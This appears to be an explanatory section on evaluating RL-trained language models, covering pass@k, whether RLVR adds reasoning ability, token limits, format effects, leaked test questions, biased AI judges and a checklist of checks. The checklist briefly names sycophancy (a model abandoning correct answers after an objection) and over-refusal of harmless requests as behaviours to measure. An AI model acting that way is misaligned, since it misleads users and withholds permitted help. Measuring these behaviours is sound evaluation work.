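Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, averaged over the questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If a model has a 10% chance per try, its chance in 16 tries is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. In practice, researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and use the formula given in *Flat-RLVR* (2026):

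$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one.

Pass@1 matters most when a user sees one reply, and pass@k when a program can check many attempts. Pass@k also shows whether further RL would have any successes to reinforce. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, so that, averaged over the two, pass@1 is 30% and pass@16 is about 91%. If training changes those chances to 90% and zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

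*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how RL can cause this. The losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no success, so GRPO rarely reinforces the correct solution. Updates from other problems can make that solution even less likely.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

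The dispute began in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that RL with verifiable rewards makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve given enough tries. It argued that distillation, by contrast, could give a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

Several later results support the same conclusion. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring it close to its RL-trained counterpart. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved only after RL, and found that the original model solved all 29 when it had 64 tries at each. *Flat-RLVR* tested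 another small Qwen model with 256 tries per problem. After GRPO, the model could no longer solve an average of 6.3% of problems, but it could solve 5.4% that it couldn't before. That net loss is too small to mean much, because the average includes three AIME tests on which one problem is worth 3.3%. Luck also matters more when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

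The broadest recent evidence comes from *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026). Yang compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from, on mathematics and physics, and counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try would still fail all eight 43% of the time, so Yang subtracted the starting model's score on problems where the RL model had failed all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% held up after more sampling and a close reading.

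The rule leaves out problems where the starting model ran out of tokens in some attempts and never got the answer. Counting those as unsolved raises the net gain for one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points. All 20 models also reasoned at length from the start, so the study provides less evidence about RL on a plain base model.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) found that on tasks with tools, the RL model's lead over the base model grew as both got more attempts. If RL had only made existing successes more frequent, the lead should have shrunk. Zhai attributes the growth mainly to better use of the information the agent retrieves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, and that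 a suitable curriculum can overcome this.

For mathematics and physics, most of the measured gain from ordinary RL is probably in reliability. That gain is still useful, since a model that is right 80% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 40%. The claim that RL can never add ability goes too far, especially for tasks that require many steps and tools.

### Token limits that reward brevity

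Training that shortens responses can raise a score simply by letting more of them finish, as it may have done for Nemotron-Cascade. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points come from finishing more often and 3 from higher accuracy on finished responses.

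Yang split the score gains from RL into those from finishing more responses within the token limit and those from making finished answers more accurate. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more responses accounted for 82% of the change in score. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the RL models 68%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Yang therefore recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in RL training. In the 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly all its responses at the training limit, RL still raised the accuracy of finished physics answers by 3.2 points on average.

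A tight limit is a fair test if users will face the same one. Reporting accuracy at several limits, along with the share of responses that finish, covers both users who face a tight limit and those who don't.

### A change of format

An answer checker may reject a correct answer that lacks the expected markers. Du and colleagues graded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both strictly, with markers required, and leniently. A short RL run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the use of markers from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the lenient score changed much less. Most of the gain in the strict score therefore came from better formatting. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which is better evidence of improved reasoning.

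Format can also make a model look worse. After fine-tuning on Greek reasoning, one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models scored 83.3% in mathematics, down from 92.9%. Among responses that included the requested answer line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Much of the loss was clearly due to format, but the model may leave out the line more often on hard questions, so these scores don't prove that its reasoning was unharmed.

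### Leaked questions

Even a matched comparison can mislead if the base model's training data contained the test questions, because the new training stage may only have improved recall of the answers. Searching the training data for overlap with the test doesn't catch every leak, so a test written after that data was collected is safer. Some of the contest problems Yang included were newer than every model in the study. A gain on old questions but not on new ones is a warning sign that the model is recalling answers.

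### Judges that favor long or polished answers

Chat tests usually rely on an AI judge, and superficial features can sway its choices. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the new checkpoint writes the longer answer in 80% of pairs, it will win 56% of all pairs ($0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4$) without being any better. Comparing win rates among pairs whose answers are similar in length would expose this. The judge should also evaluate each pair in both orders, in case it favors whichever answer comes first.

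Some errors come from the software around the judge. A bug in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's code left a stray marker at the start of one model's answers, so the judge marked otherwise correct answers as wrong. After they fixed the bug, an apparent loss in the quality of the model's Greek became a gain.

People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, but agreement with one person isn't enough. Mendi and Bent had two people and an AI model sort 120 reasoning traces by the reason given for speaking. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42 and 0.53 between the model and each person, but only 0.21 between the two people. When people disagree that much, the categories need clearer definitions before anyone can say whether the judge is accurate.

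### Checks to repeat after every stage

Developers should run the same tests on every checkpoint.

| Check | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average over many samples per question, on old and new tests | Trusting a small gain on 30 questions |
| Length | Tokens in the reasoning and in the answer, and the share of responses that finish | Testing only at a tight token limit |
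| Instruction following | Share of responses that meet every checkable requirement | Testing only the kinds of instruction used in training |
| Chat quality | Win rate against the previous checkpoint, with both orders and similar lengths | Relying on the judge that supplied the reward |
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, with the reasoning scored separately | Using a single set of requests |
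| Over-refusal | Share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model declines | Leaving it out when refusals improve |
| Sycophancy | Share of correct answers that the model abandons after an objection | Using only one form of objection |
| Faithfulness | Share of hint-driven answers that admit the hint, plus a test that alters the reasoning | Comparing rates from different hints or judges |
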